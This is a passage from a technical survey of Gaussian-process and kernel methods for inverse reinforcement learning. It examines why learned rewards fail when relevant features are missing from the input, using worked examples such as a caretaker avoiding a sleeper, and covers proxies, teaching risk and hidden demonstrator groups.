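log P(D | r) + log P(u, θ | X_u),

where D stands for the demonstrations and X_u for the positions of the inducing points. The first part adds up Q(s, a) − V(s) over all demonstrated steps, with V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b). This is the maximum causal entropy model, so the demonstrators may make mistakes. Maximising the first part alone would be possible, but as Levine and colleagues point out, the resulting reward would probably have no meaningful structure and would not carry over to a new map.

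The second part supplies the structure. Writing K for K_{u,u} and n for the number of inducing points, it equals

−½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| − (n/2) log 2π + log P(θ).

The first of these terms is strongly negative when similar states have very different rewards. With the kernel from the wall example, if two tiles' distances from the wall differ by half a metre, the prior density of the rewards (−1, −1) is between five and six times that of (0, −1). If the distances differ by three metres, (0, −1) is more probable, because the two rewards are almost independent and the prior is centred on zero. The demonstrations can outweigh the prior, but only if the choices in them are improbable enough under the smoother reward.

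Many reward functions pass through the same inducing points, and the exact score would average over all of them, but that average has no closed form. Levine and colleagues instead use only the mean of these functions, the r of step 3, which is equivalent to assuming that the rewards between inducing points have no variance. They argue that this does little harm, since they would use the same mean to predict rewards on a new map. It does discard the Gaussian process's estimate of uncertainty about unfamiliar states, which they suggest future versions could use as a warning.

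#### Learning which features matter

With several features, GPIRL gives each its own weight inside the kernel:

k(x_i, x_j) = β exp( −½ Σ_k Λ_k (x_ik − x_jk)² ),

where x_ik is the value of feature k in state i. A large Λ_k means that even a small difference in feature k allows very different rewards. If Λ_k is zero, the feature has no influence. Suppose the input records the distance to the wall and the distance to the nearest potted plant, and the caretaker doesn't care about plants. The learner can then raise its score by shrinking the plant's weight, and the reward it learned in a building full of plants will still apply in a building without any.

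On its own, however, this score would favour a trivial reward that is zero everywhere. If all the relevance weights shrink to zero, every inducing point becomes perfectly correlated with every other, |K| goes to zero, and −½ log|K| grows without limit, while the other terms stay finite as long as the rewards also shrink to zero. To rule out this solution, Levine and colleagues assume a little noise in the positions of the inducing points, so that no two can coincide exactly. They also add −½ tr(K⁻²) to log P(θ), which heavily penalises kernels that make one inducing reward a fixed function of another. A further penalty, −Σ_k log(Λ_k + 1), keeps the number of relevant features small.

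Inducing points also keep the computation manageable. The time to invert K grows with the cube of its size, so using 128 inducing points instead of all 1,024 states of a 32 by 32 grid makes that step about 500 times faster. In principle, a reward with two constant regions needs only two well-placed points. But nobody knows the right places in advance, so in practice the points have to cover the range of feature values.

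#### Sharp edges and restarts

The kernel above favours rewards that vary at the same rate everywhere. Many rewards don't. A rule such as "keep two metres from the archive door" has one sharp edge and is flat on either side of it. For such cases GPIRL can first pass each feature through an S-shaped curve,

w_k(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − m_k)/ℓ_k)),

and apply the kernel to the results. With the centre m_k at 2 metres and the width ℓ_k at 0.1, distances of 1.5 and 2.5 metres become 0.007 and 0.993, which are far apart, while 2.5 and 4 metres become almost identical. The reward can then change abruptly at two metres without having to be jagged elsewhere. The learner estimates the centres and widths along with everything else.

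This makes the search harder because the score has many local peaks. Once a curve has become very steep in the wrong place, moving its centre slightly barely changes the score, so the search stops there. Levine and colleagues had to restart the search from a few random settings to find good solutions consistently with the S-shaped version.

### Coloured objects and police cars

Levine and colleagues designed Objectworld for this method. It is a grid of coloured objects, and Choi and Kim later tested BNP-FIRL on it. In the main experiments the grid is 32 by 32. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and each action has a 30% chance of moving it in a different random direction. Every object has an inner and an outer colour. A cell earns a positive reward if it is within three cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within two cells of an object with outer colour 2. It earns a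 negative reward if it meets only the first condition, and zero otherwise.

The input gives the distance from each cell to the nearest object of each inner and each outer colour. That makes four distances with two colours and 24 with twelve, but only two of them affect the reward in either case. An alternative version replaces each distance with 32 yes/no threshold features, which gives 768 features for twelve colours.

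Given 16 or more demonstrations, each a path of eight steps, GPIRL consistently learned rewards whose optimal policies did as well as those for the true reward. This is little data, since 16 paths can visit at most an eighth of the cells. With 32 paths, GPIRL continued to do as well as the number of colours rose to twelve. Maximum entropy with a weighted sum did worse because it could not express the reward. FIRL also did worse, probably because it assumes that every demonstrated action is optimal and these demonstrators made mistakes.

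The highway test uses a more everyday task, driving on a three-lane road at up to four times the speed of the traffic. The agent should go as fast as possible, but never at more than double the traffic's speed within two car lengths of a police vehicle. The inputs are the agent's speed and lane and its distances to cars, motorcycles, civilian vehicles and police vehicles, ahead and behind, in each lane. The reward for a given speed depends on the distance to the police, so a weighted sum of the inputs fails again.

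When given yes/no features, the methods differed only modestly on the training highways, but the gap was large on four new random highways. The older methods had evidently found rewards that worked on the training highways without depending on the right features. So a good score on the training map is weak evidence that a method has found the right features, even when all of them are in the input.

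Levine and colleagues repeated the highway test with human drivers, and GPIRL did about as well as it had with synthetic ones. This supports the behavioural model, since it still worked despite real people's errors. The result is weaker evidence about human motives, because Levine and colleagues describe the drivers as demonstrating a policy of not exceeding speed 2 near police cars. The researchers had therefore chosen the goal themselves, and every quantity in it was among the inputs.

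All of these tests add irrelevant inputs, and none withholds a relevant one. Levine and colleagues also say that they chose tasks that are hard for weighted sums, and that the older method should do comparably well with good linear features. A researcher could easily test the effect of a missing input by deleting the distance to outer colour 2 from Objectworld's inputs and leaving the demonstrators' reward unchanged. The best cells and the penalised cells would then look alike in the one relevant distance that remained, because both lie near outer colour 1.

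Even so, deleting that one input would not fully remove the feature. The inner-colour distances still give the distance to the nearest object of any kind. If that object is closer than the nearest object of every other outer colour, it must have outer colour 2. A sufficiently flexible learner could use this, so a clean test would have to remove the inner-colour distances as well.

### "Much less expressive features"

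Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, extended the approach to continuous movement, such as steering a simulated car. Calculating the probability of a demonstration normally requires comparing it with every alternative, which is hopeless when both states and actions are continuous and have many dimensions. Their method compares it only with small variations of the same path. Let g be the slope of the total reward with respect to the demonstrated actions and H the matrix of its second derivatives. For d action variables in all, the approximate log likelihood is

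½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π.

The expression is large when the demonstration is at a sharp local peak, where the slope is zero and any small change in the actions greatly reduces the reward. The method can therefore learn from a driver who takes each turn well on a badly chosen route. But it learns little from the choice of route itself, such as a caretaker's detour around someone sleeping.

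One variant learns a weighted sum of features, and the other puts a Gaussian process over them. Levine and Koltun write that the Gaussian-process variant "can work with much less expressive features". If that meant features that omit part of what the demonstrator cares about, it would be the first result of its kind.

The experiment behind the remark uses a simulated robot arm with two joints. The reward has a central peak surrounded by four pits, depending on the position of the arm's tip, and it penalises large joint forces. The expressive features are 25 bumps spread evenly over the plane, each high when the tip is near its centre. A weighted sum of these bumps fits the true reward well. In the other condition, the features are the tip's two coordinates. A weighted sum of these is a tilted plane with no peaks or pits, so it cannot fit the true reward, and only the Gaussian-process variant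 learned the reward in this condition.

But the two coordinates give the tip's exact position, so they fully determine the position part of the reward and are enough to compute all 25 bumps. "Less expressive" here refers to what a weighted sum can do with the features. The coordinates contain at least as much information as the bumps, so the result concerns a missing combination of features. Levine and Koltun acknowledge this limit in their closing discussion. They note that the nonlinear variant still relies on features to generalise to unseen regions, and they call for better ways of constructing them.

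In another test, people drove a simulated car in three styles, and there was no true reward to compare against. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h, against 158.2 km/h in held-out human driving. The learned tailgater averaged 97.5 km/h, against the human's 115.3 km/h. The input covered speed, lane position and the areas around other cars. The human tailgater may have cared about something missing from this input, but local approximation or too few examples could equally well explain the gap.

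### Adding a layer, and modelling value instead of reward

A Gaussian process over raw features works badly when states with similar features have opposite rewards. Jin, Damianou and colleagues illustrate this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) with Binary World, a test that Wulfmeier and colleagues devised. Each cell of a grid is red or blue, and its input is the nine colours in the 3 by 3 block centred on it. The reward is +1 if exactly four of the nine are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise.

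The kernel's assumption that similar inputs have similar rewards is almost exactly wrong here. Changing one colour can turn the best reward into the worst, but two blocks with four blue cells each can differ in eight places and still have the same reward. Relevance weights can't fix this because all nine colours matter equally.

The deep version puts a second Gaussian process in between. The first maps the supplied features X to a few hidden features B, the model adds a little noise to give D, and the second maps D to the reward:

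P(demonstrations, r, D, B | X) = P(demonstrations | r) P(r | D) P(D | B) P(B | X).

In Binary World, a useful hidden feature would be the number of blue cells, because the reward is a simple function of that count but a complicated function of the nine colours. The probability of the demonstrations has no closed form here either, so Jin and colleagues maximise a lower bound on it. Their deep method and GPIRL both did well on the training grid, but the deep method did clearly better on new grids. In a plot of its hidden features, the +1 and −1 states form separate clusters, although they are mixed together in the input.

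Jin and colleagues propose the method for cases where the given features cannot capture "the complexity or essence of the reward". Their experiments deal with complexity. They write that the method uncovered how Binary World generates its rewards "by simply observing the traces of actions", but the learner also had the nine colours, which determine the number of blue cells. For a new state, the method computes D from X and the reward from D, so the reward is still a function of X, regardless of the number of layers.

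Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, made a different change, which affects the reward class in a less obvious way. They put the Gaussian process on f(s) = r(s) + γV\*(s), the reward of a state plus the discounted value of continuing from it. The reward then follows by subtraction,

r(s) = f(s) − γ max_a Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) f(s′),

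and the learner never has to solve the decision process. Two tiles with the same features can now receive different rewards if their neighbours differ. This might look like a way to single out the archive strip. But a dry, wide tile whose neighbours are all dry and wide gets (1 − γ) times the same f wherever it is in the building.

However, features that suffice for the reward may not suffice for f, because the value of a tile depends on its distance from the destination, which "wet" and "narrow" do not indicate. Li and Burdick tested accuracy on a 5 by 5 Objectworld with the colour distances in the input, where this problem is less likely to arise.

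### "No assumptions about the form of the reward function"

Qiao and Beling (2012) make the boldest claim about Gaussian-process rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, they write that their method "makes no assumptions about the form of the reward function".

Their learner turns each demonstrated choice into a set of comparisons: at this state, the demonstrator preferred action a to action b. The probability of such a preference is

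P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / (√2 σ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution and σ is the amount of noise. If a is better by exactly σ, the demonstrator picks it 76% of the time. The reward for each action has its own Gaussian process, and for fixed kernel parameters the search for the most probable rewards has no false peaks.

The claim is fair as a contrast with weighted sums, and the experiments support it to that extent. On small grids with few demonstrations, the method reached the teacher's goal more often than Ng and Russell's linear method. In another test, an underpowered car had to rock its way out of a valley. The learner saw the teacher's behaviour in only 60 of 120 states, but the policy based on its predicted rewards performed about as well as the policy based on the true rewards.

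But the claim is wrong if read literally. Qiao and Beling describe every state by a feature vector φ(s) with d entries between 0 and 1, and they use the same kind of bell-shaped kernel as GPIRL. They therefore assume that the reward for an action depends only on φ(s) and varies smoothly with it. They also assume that, before any data, the rewards of different actions are unrelated. The first assumption excludes nothing in the car simulation, because φ(s) is the car's position and velocity, which make up the whole state. In a building where φ(s) records only "wet" and "narrow", the same assumption excludes a reward that depends on being in the archive strip.

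### What a universal kernel can approximate

There is a theorem behind the idea that Gaussian processes can represent "any" reward. Micchelli, Xu and Zhang (2006), in *Universal Kernels*, asked which functions one can approximate by sums of the form

g(x) = c₁ k(x, x₁) + c₂ k(x, x₂) + … + c_n k(x, x_n).

GPIRL returns a sum of this form, where x₁, …, x_n are the inducing points and K⁻¹u gives the coefficients. Micchelli and colleagues call a kernel *universal* if, for every compact subset Z of the input space, every continuous function f on Z and every ε > 0, some sum g of this form with points from Z satisfies |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for all x in Z. When the inputs are lists of d numbers, "compact" means closed and bounded.

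They prove that a kernel is universal if it has the form

k(x, x′) = ∫ exp(−σ‖x − x′‖²) dμ(σ), with σ ≥ 0,

where μ is any finite measure that does not put all its weight on σ = 0. The Gaussian kernel exp(−α‖x − x′‖²) is a special case for every α > 0. GPIRL's relevance kernel becomes a Gaussian kernel if one stretches each feature by the square root of its weight, so it is universal too, as long as no relevance weight is zero.

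On a map with finitely many states, every function of the features counts as continuous, even one with sharp edges, so the theorem covers every reward that the features determine, including Binary World's. GPIRL's kernel can approximate that reward arbitrarily closely, and GPIRL was weak on new grids because of how much data it needed. The theorem does not limit the number of terms in the sum or involve demonstrations, so it does not show whether a learner will find the right sum. Consistency theorems address that question.

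The theorem covers only functions of the inputs, which limits how much it can help with missing features. If the inputs are all yes/no, a universal kernel adds no new reward functions, because conjunctions can already express every function of those inputs. It does add some for continuous inputs such as distances, although a designer who used enough thresholds could also approximate any continuous reward with conjunctions.

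The archive strip and an ordinary dry, wide tile have identical input features, so a Gaussian process gives them the same reward even with a universal kernel. If the input also included the robot's position, a Gaussian process would need less data than a table with one number per tile, because a penalty learned on one tile of the strip would extend to its neighbours.

### Kernel methods and preference comparisons since 2025

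*Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025), a review of Bayesian methods, still presents Gaussian processes as a way to represent the reward in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning as a function of the "observed input".

*Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2025) uses kernels without the probability distribution. It looks for the reward in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which consists of sums like g(x) above and their limits. The method is designed for mean-field games, in which each member of a large population responds to the population as a whole. In a traffic-routing game where drivers' preferences reverse depending on the state, it reproduced the drivers' policy with less than a tenth of the error of a weighted sum with a similar number of parameters.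 Like Objectworld, this comparison tests whether the learner can combine its inputs nonlinearly.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to long-run average reward and proved that its optimisation converges. The reward can depend on the state, the action and the distribution of the whole population, so it can take crowding on a road as an input. However, the demonstrations come from a single equilibrium, in which that distribution never changes, so including it doesn't help much. A dislike of crowded roads would produce the same data as a dislike of those particular roads, and only the kernel's prior assumptions could distinguish the two.

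Other recent papers learn from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person sees two options, such as two settings of a machine, and says which is better. *DT-PBO* (2025) summarises the standard method, in which the learner places a Gaussian-process prior on a hidden score f, uses a likelihood for pairwise choices, and applies Bayes' rule. The likelihood is Qiao and Beling's formula with f(x) and f(x′) in place of the two Q values. This method is much simpler because it doesn't require solving a decision process. The posterior is still not Gaussian, and a common approximation is a Gaussian fitted around its highest point.

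*Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses this model to search for a person's preferred option, and *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data Via Multi-Modal* (2026) combines comparisons with numerical measurements to tune controllers. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) is more recent still.

Comparisons give more direct evidence about a person's preferences than actions do, but f is again a function of the description x. Suppose the caretaker compares two routes that have the same description, but only one passes the sleeper. The difference f(x) − f(x′) is zero whatever f is, so the model gives each answer a probability of one half.

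## Why no function of the input can express an absent feature

Decision trees, logical formulas and Gaussian processes all give the archive strip the same reward as any other dry, wide floor, because a function must give identical inputs the same output. This also applies to neural networks and to any future method that computes reward from the same input.

### The argument

Let s be a complete situation, including everything that matters to the demonstrator, even if the decision process doesn't record it. Let x(s) be the input representation of s, and let R\*(s) be the true reward of s.

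1. The learned reward is a function of the input: R̂(s) = g(x(s)) for some function g.
2. So if two situations s and s′ have the same input, R̂(s) = R̂(s′).
3. There are two situations with the same input and different true rewards: x(s) = x(s′), but R\*(s) ≠ R\*(s′).
4. So R̂ is wrong in at least one of them, whatever g is.

The argument is valid, so anyone who objects has to reject premise 1 or premise 3. Premise 1 describes how the methods work. Those of Levine and colleagues and of Choi and Kim, for example, compute the reward from supplied features alone. Models that also infer a hidden label for each demonstrator are an exception. Premise 3 is true whenever a feature is absent. It is false for "wet and narrow" because any two tiles that agree on both inputs have the same true reward, so a conjunction of the inputs can express that reward.

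The argument also puts a lower limit on the error. If the true rewards of s and s′ differ by d, any single number assigned to both is off by at least d/2 for one of them. If the archive strip is worth −1 and other dry, wide floor is worth 0, the best compromise is −0.5, which is off by 0.5 on both.

A prior over functions doesn't avoid the problem, because it gives probability only to functions of x. In a Gaussian process, the rewards of s and s′, which share the input x, each have variance k(x, x) and also have covariance k(x, x), so their correlation is exactly 1. A universal kernel doesn't remove this limit, because every g it can approximate gives s and s′ the same reward.

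The argument is about rewards, and a wrong reward can sometimes produce the right behaviour. At the archive door, the policy can use the robot's position even though the reward learner can't. If the detour happens to cross wet tiles, a reward for wet floor will send the robot round the strip. This can't happen in the sleeper's case, because the policy, like the reward learner, receives the same state every evening.

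In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out that when a data set omits something the demonstrator saw, the same recorded observation can lead to two different actions, and no policy based on the record can match both. In their simplest test, an agent crosses an open area and then turns left or right depending on a hidden variable, while the learner receives only the agent's position. Standard inverse reinforcement learning correctly predicted almost every action outside the region where the agent had to choose, but only 67.9% of the actions inside it. Accuracy inside the region may have exceeded 50% because some positions there reveal which way the agent has begun to turn.

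### What the learner converges to

When the true reward lies outside the reward class, more data can't bring the estimate to the truth, but the estimate usually still settles somewhere. To say where, we need a measure of how badly a model predicts. For a choice between actions, let P₀(a) be the actual frequency of action a and P(a) the probability the model gives it. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is

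K(P₀, P) = Σ_a P₀(a) log( P₀(a) / P(a) ),

with natural logarithms. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It equals the average log likelihood per observation that the model loses compared with a perfect one. In inverse reinforcement learning, each candidate reward predicts a distribution over actions in every state through the behavioural model, and the relevant divergence is the average over the states in the demonstrations.

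Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior of a wrong model ends up inside a set he called the asymptotic carrier. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, proved that, for nonparametric models, the posterior concentrates near the member of the model with the smallest divergence from the true distribution. The posterior concentrates because Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods, so a small average disadvantage per observation eventually becomes overwhelming.

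Their theorem requires that the observations be independent draws from one distribution, that the prior put enough probability near the closest member, and that the model not be too complex for the amount of data. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, showed by example that the usual requirement on the prior, some probability in every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of the target, is not enough alone. None of these papers is about inverse reinforcement learning, where successive steps of one demonstration depend on each other. The theorem fits better if each whole demonstration counts as one observation, or if the demonstrator faces the same choice on many separate occasions.

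"Closest" here means closest in predicted behaviour, so rewards that predict the same behaviour are equally close. Berk's carrier can therefore contain more than one point, and the posterior need not converge to any one of them. For example, if a learner doesn't know the value of either of two routes, adding 5 to both values leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the data can determine only the difference between them.

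### A path, a detour and a hidden condition

Suppose the caretaker has to choose each evening between a path beside the wall and a detour. The path is worth 0 if nobody is asleep behind the wall and −2 if somebody is. The detour is always worth −1, and the learner knows this. The caretaker knows whether somebody is asleep and follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1 (in the usual terminology, a temperature of 1). The probability of taking the path is therefore

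- 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 73.1% if nobody is asleep;
- 1 / (1 + e) = 26.9% if somebody is.

If somebody is asleep on 10% of evenings, the caretaker takes the path on 0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 26.9% = 68.5% of all evenings.

The learner has the same input every evening, so it can give the path only one value, v. Its behavioural model then predicts the path with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(v+1)). This equals 68.5% when v = log(0.685 / 0.315) − 1, or about −0.22. Other values fit worse:

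| Value given to the path | Predicted share of evenings on the path | Divergence from the caretaker's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 0.0053 |
| −0.22 | 68.5% | 0 |
| −1 | 50.0% | 0.070 |
| −2 | 26.9% | 0.375 |

Over 1,000 evenings, even the small divergence in the top row typically multiplies the odds in favour of −0.22 over 0 by about 190. With enough data, any learner that can choose v freely will therefore end up at −0.22, whether it uses a table, a tree, a Gaussian process or a neural network.

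The smallest divergence in the table is zero. The learner predicts the caretaker's choices as well as possible without knowing about the sleeper, but its reward is wrong every evening because it values the path at −0.22, when the true value is either 0 or −2.

The archive strip is different because the demonstrations do record where the robot was. Suppose the caretaker faces two forks equally often, and the reward learner receives the same input at both. At one fork the path crosses ordinary floor and has value 0, and at the other it crosses the strip and has value −2. The caretaker takes the path 73.1% of the time at the first fork and 26.9% at the second, but the learner has to predict the same percentage for both. Its best fit is v = −1, which predicts 50% at each fork, with a divergence of 0.11.

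The behavioural model can match the 68.5% only by treating some sensible detours as mistakes. Benac and colleagues give a medical example. Suppose Treatment A is better for patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B is better for everyone else. Doctors always choose correctly, but the data set omits blood pressure. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure, a standard learner may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the doctors' choices were wrong. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 would estimate B's advantage as log 3, or about 1.1, for every patient, including those who need A.

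#### When the frequency changes

The robot values the path at −0.22, which happens to be close to the path's true average of −0.2 in the building where it learned. A robot that cannot detect the sleeper should take the path there, since −0.2 is better than the detour's −1. Suppose the tenants then change, and somebody is asleep behind the wall on 90% of evenings. The path's true average falls to −1.8, but the robot's input is the same as before. It therefore still values the path at −0.22 and takes it, losing an average of 0.8 per choice compared with the detour.

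A robot that could detect the sleeper would average −0.9 in the new conditions. Only 0.1 of the 0.9 shortfall comes from the missing sensor, and the other 0.8 comes from the learned reward. More demonstrations from before the change wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of −0.22 more precise.

New demonstrations would help. Under the new tenants the caretaker takes the path on 31.5% of evenings, and a learner trained on those choices values it at −1.78. Both numbers combine the caretaker's reward with how often somebody was asleep during training, so neither measures the reward alone.

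*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends its transfer guarantee to demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the objective. If some nearby reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour, the learned reward transfers as well as that behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error. That condition fails here because no single value for the path explains the caretaker's choices, which imply −0.22 under the old tenants and −1.78 under the new ones.

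#### When the frequency stays the same

The learned value was close to the true average because waking the sleeper was only moderately bad. Suppose instead that waking the sleeper is worth −20 and that somebody is asleep on 6.3% of evenings. The caretaker practically never takes the path on those evenings and takes it 73.1% of the time on the others, which again makes 68.5% overall. The data are the same as before, so the learner again arrives at −0.22. But the path's true average is now −1.26, so the robot should take the detour even if nothing changes.

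No learner can distinguish these two worlds from the caretaker's choices alone. Once waking somebody is bad enough that the caretaker almost always avoids it, making it several times worse hardly changes the behaviour.

The same problem arises when people compare options instead of demonstrating. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's answers but is missing from the learner's input. They proved that standard preference learning, given unlimited comparisons of random pairs, ranks options by *Borda count*, the average probability that an option beats the others. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average value, which they proved no algorithm can always recover from comparisons alone.

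One of their experiments shows how large the difference can be. Each option is a number a between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 are always worth a, and the rest are worth either 2a or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. Every option is worth a on average, so the best is a = 1. But when the coin toss makes that option worth nothing, it loses to every option below 0.8. Its Borda count is therefore only 0.55, the same as that of an option worth 0.45, while an option just below 0.8 has a count of almost 0.9. The utilities that a standard learner estimated closely matched the Borda count.

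Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if the hidden context adds independent noise to every option, drawn from the same reasonably well-behaved distribution. The caretaker's problem doesn't meet this condition, because the sleeper affects the value of the path but not the value of the detour.

Sometimes the hidden condition also changes what an action leads to, and then a learner can fail even when it has the right kind of reward function. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a driving example in which the reward is proportional to the distance from the car in front. That car's deceleration affects both the driver's action and the resulting distance, but the learner doesn't observe it. In such a case, inverse reinforcement learning with standard off-policy evaluation, which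 uses recorded drives to estimate how well another policy would do, isn't guaranteed to produce a policy as good as the driver's.

### Can a proxy stand in?

However, real inputs contain many correlated quantities, and one of them may indicate the absent feature well enough. Suppose the input also records whether the corridor light is off. Somebody is asleep on 20 of 200 evenings, and the light is off on 18 of those 20. It is also off on 9 of the other 180. The learner can now value the path at −1.31 when the light is off and −0.03 when it is on, so the robot takes the detour only when the light is off.

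This robot can cope with the new tenants. With somebody asleep on 180 evenings in 200, a light as reliable as before is on for 37 evenings, 18 of them with a sleeper. On those 37 evenings the path is worth −0.97 on average, which is still slightly better than the detour. The robot makes the right choice in both conditions, so the loss of 0.8 disappears.

The improvement depends on the light going off when people sleep. In a building where the light is always on, the robot always takes the path, and with a sleeper on 90% of evenings it loses 0.8 per choice again. If the light is always off and somebody is asleep on only 10% of evenings, the robot always takes the detour and also loses 0.8 per choice, because the detour is usually unnecessary.

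A proxy can thus stand in for both the archive strip and the sleeper, but only where the correlation holds. Premise 3 remains true because some evenings still have the same light but different true rewards, though fewer of them appear in the training data.

High predictive accuracy doesn't show whether a learner is relying on a proxy. Benac and colleagues trained a standard learner on a simulated cancer treatment, in which an expert decides each month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy. With only the month as input, the learner predicted 87.9% of the expert's decisions. With every variable except the weakest predictor, a tissue measurement, it predicted 93.7%. The month alone was so predictive because most of the simulated patients were of one type, so they were treated on much the same schedule. A reward that depends only on the month would presumably work much less well for a patient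 with a faster-growing tumour.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could do better, but a small mistake in its account of how the work leads to the goal might make it mispredict more than one day. A learner trained only to predict the recorded actions could then select the wrong explanation. Similarly, they point out that a good plan can look irrational if the person has more information than the model assumes.

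### A separate number for every state

One can also reject premise 3 by making sure that no two states ever have the same input. The simplest way is a kernel on state identity:

k(s, s′) = β if s and s′ are the same state, and 0 otherwise.

A Gaussian process with this kernel is Ramachandran and Amir's table of independent rewards, one per state, with a Gaussian prior on each entry. It can memorise any pattern on the training map. It can penalise the archive strip, and it can penalise "wet and narrow" tiles one by one without forming the combination.

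The pattern does not transfer to a new building. GPIRL predicts the reward of each new state from the kernel's value between that state and each inducing point. With the identity kernel, all these values are zero, so every tile in the new building gets a reward of zero, the prior mean.

Adding the identity kernel to a kernel on features is a better idea. The reward of a tile is then the sum of a part that depends on its features and a remainder specific to that tile. Take ten dry, wide tiles, one of which lies on the strip and has a reward of −1, while the others have a reward of 0. Suppose that the learner could see these rewards directly and that both parts have a prior variance of 1. It would estimate the shared part at −1/11, or −0.09, and assign the other −0.91 to the strip tile. These estimates fit the training building perfectly, but in a new building every dry, wide tile gets −0.09,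 including the tiles in front of the new archive door.

That is still better than a purely feature-based reward, which would give all ten tiles the same value and carry more of the strip's penalty into the new building. But as with the older methods in GPIRL's highway test, a good score on the training map is no evidence that the reward will be right elsewhere.

The identity kernel does not help with the sleeper. The tile by the wall still has only one entry in the table, and that entry converges to −0.22. A learner could give each tile a separate number for each date, which would fit every past evening but could not predict the next one. So a state-identity kernel repairs the missing combination and the unlisted part of the state, but only on the training map.

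### A richer description

The most effective response is to add the missing information to the input. "Distance to the nearest archive door", unlike the robot's position, makes premise 3 false for the strip in every building where someone can measure that distance.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, worked out how much such additions help when the true reward is a weighted sum. The demonstrator's reward is w\*·φ(s), with w\* scaled to length 1, but the learner receives only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix that may, for example, delete some of the features. They define the *teaching risk* as

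ρ = max w\*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The vectors v with Av = 0 are the feature differences that the learner cannot detect, so ρ measures how much such a difference can matter to the demonstrator. If the learner exactly matches the demonstrator's feature totals as the learner observes them, its loss in true reward is at most ρ times the distance between their full feature totals.

In their example, five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. A perfect demonstrator heads right and then alternates between the two best cells. A policy that heads left and alternates between the two worst cells looks identical to the learner, so the learner may do the opposite of what the demonstrator wants. The teaching risk is 1, the maximum. Adding a feature for the rightmost cell lowers the risk to 0.77,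 and also adding one for the leftmost cell lowers it to 0.45.

A high teaching risk does not always lead to a large loss. When Haug and colleagues gave learners random partial views of a 20 by 20 grid, many high-risk learners still performed well, especially when the discount factor was close to 1. With so little discounting, a learner loses little reward by walking a long way, so it needs to recognise only one good place.

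For a machine, they note, teaching a feature could mean installing a sensor. Detecting the sleeper requires one, since no map shows who is asleep tonight. If the learner received the signal from a microphone behind the wall as input, premise 3 would be false for the sleeper too. The argument would still apply to whatever the longer description leaves out, such as whether the person behind the wall is a light sleeper.

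Longer descriptions also have drawbacks. Twelve yes/no features divide the floor into 4,096 cells, most of which will contain no demonstrations. Each added feature is another potential proxy.

Clinicians' decisions can remain hard to predict from real records even after many variables are added. Benac and colleagues also studied how clinicians treated low blood pressure in intensive care, where the options were no treatment, fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, or both. With only the time as input, a standard learner predicted 54.8% of the decisions. Adding variables with little predictive value raised this to 55.2%, and using all 14 recorded clinical variables raised it to 63.2%. The remaining error may come partly from information the clinicians had and the record lacks, such as what they saw at the bedside, and partly from clinicians who would treat the same patient differently.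 The accuracy figure alone doesn't separate the two.

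## Hidden groups of demonstrators as a partial exception

Premise 1 of that argument is that the learned reward is a function of the input. Some Bayesian nonparametric methods drop this premise. They attach a hidden label c to each trajectory (a recorded sequence of states and actions) and learn a separate reward function g_c for each label, so the reward of a situation s is g_c(x(s)). The tile beside the wall can then have different rewards on Monday and Tuesday evenings, even though its input is the same. If the labels happened to separate the evenings with a sleeper from the others, they would partly make up for the missing sensor.

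### A mixture with an unknown number of rewards

The original purpose was to handle demonstrations from several people. A year before BNP-FIRL, Choi and Kim's *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012) considered a pool of trajectories from demonstrators with different rewards. The trajectories are not labeled by demonstrator, and the number of demonstrators is unknown. An earlier method by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also grouped trajectories by reward, but the user had to specify the number of groups.

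Choi and Kim used a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over probability distributions. It has a base distribution, here an ordinary prior over reward functions, and a concentration parameter α. A distribution drawn from the process puts all its probability on an infinite list of separate reward functions, so several trajectories can share exactly the same one. Any finite set of trajectories uses only finitely many of these functions.

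In practice, the learner needs only the resulting odds for grouping. If M trajectories already have groups, the next one

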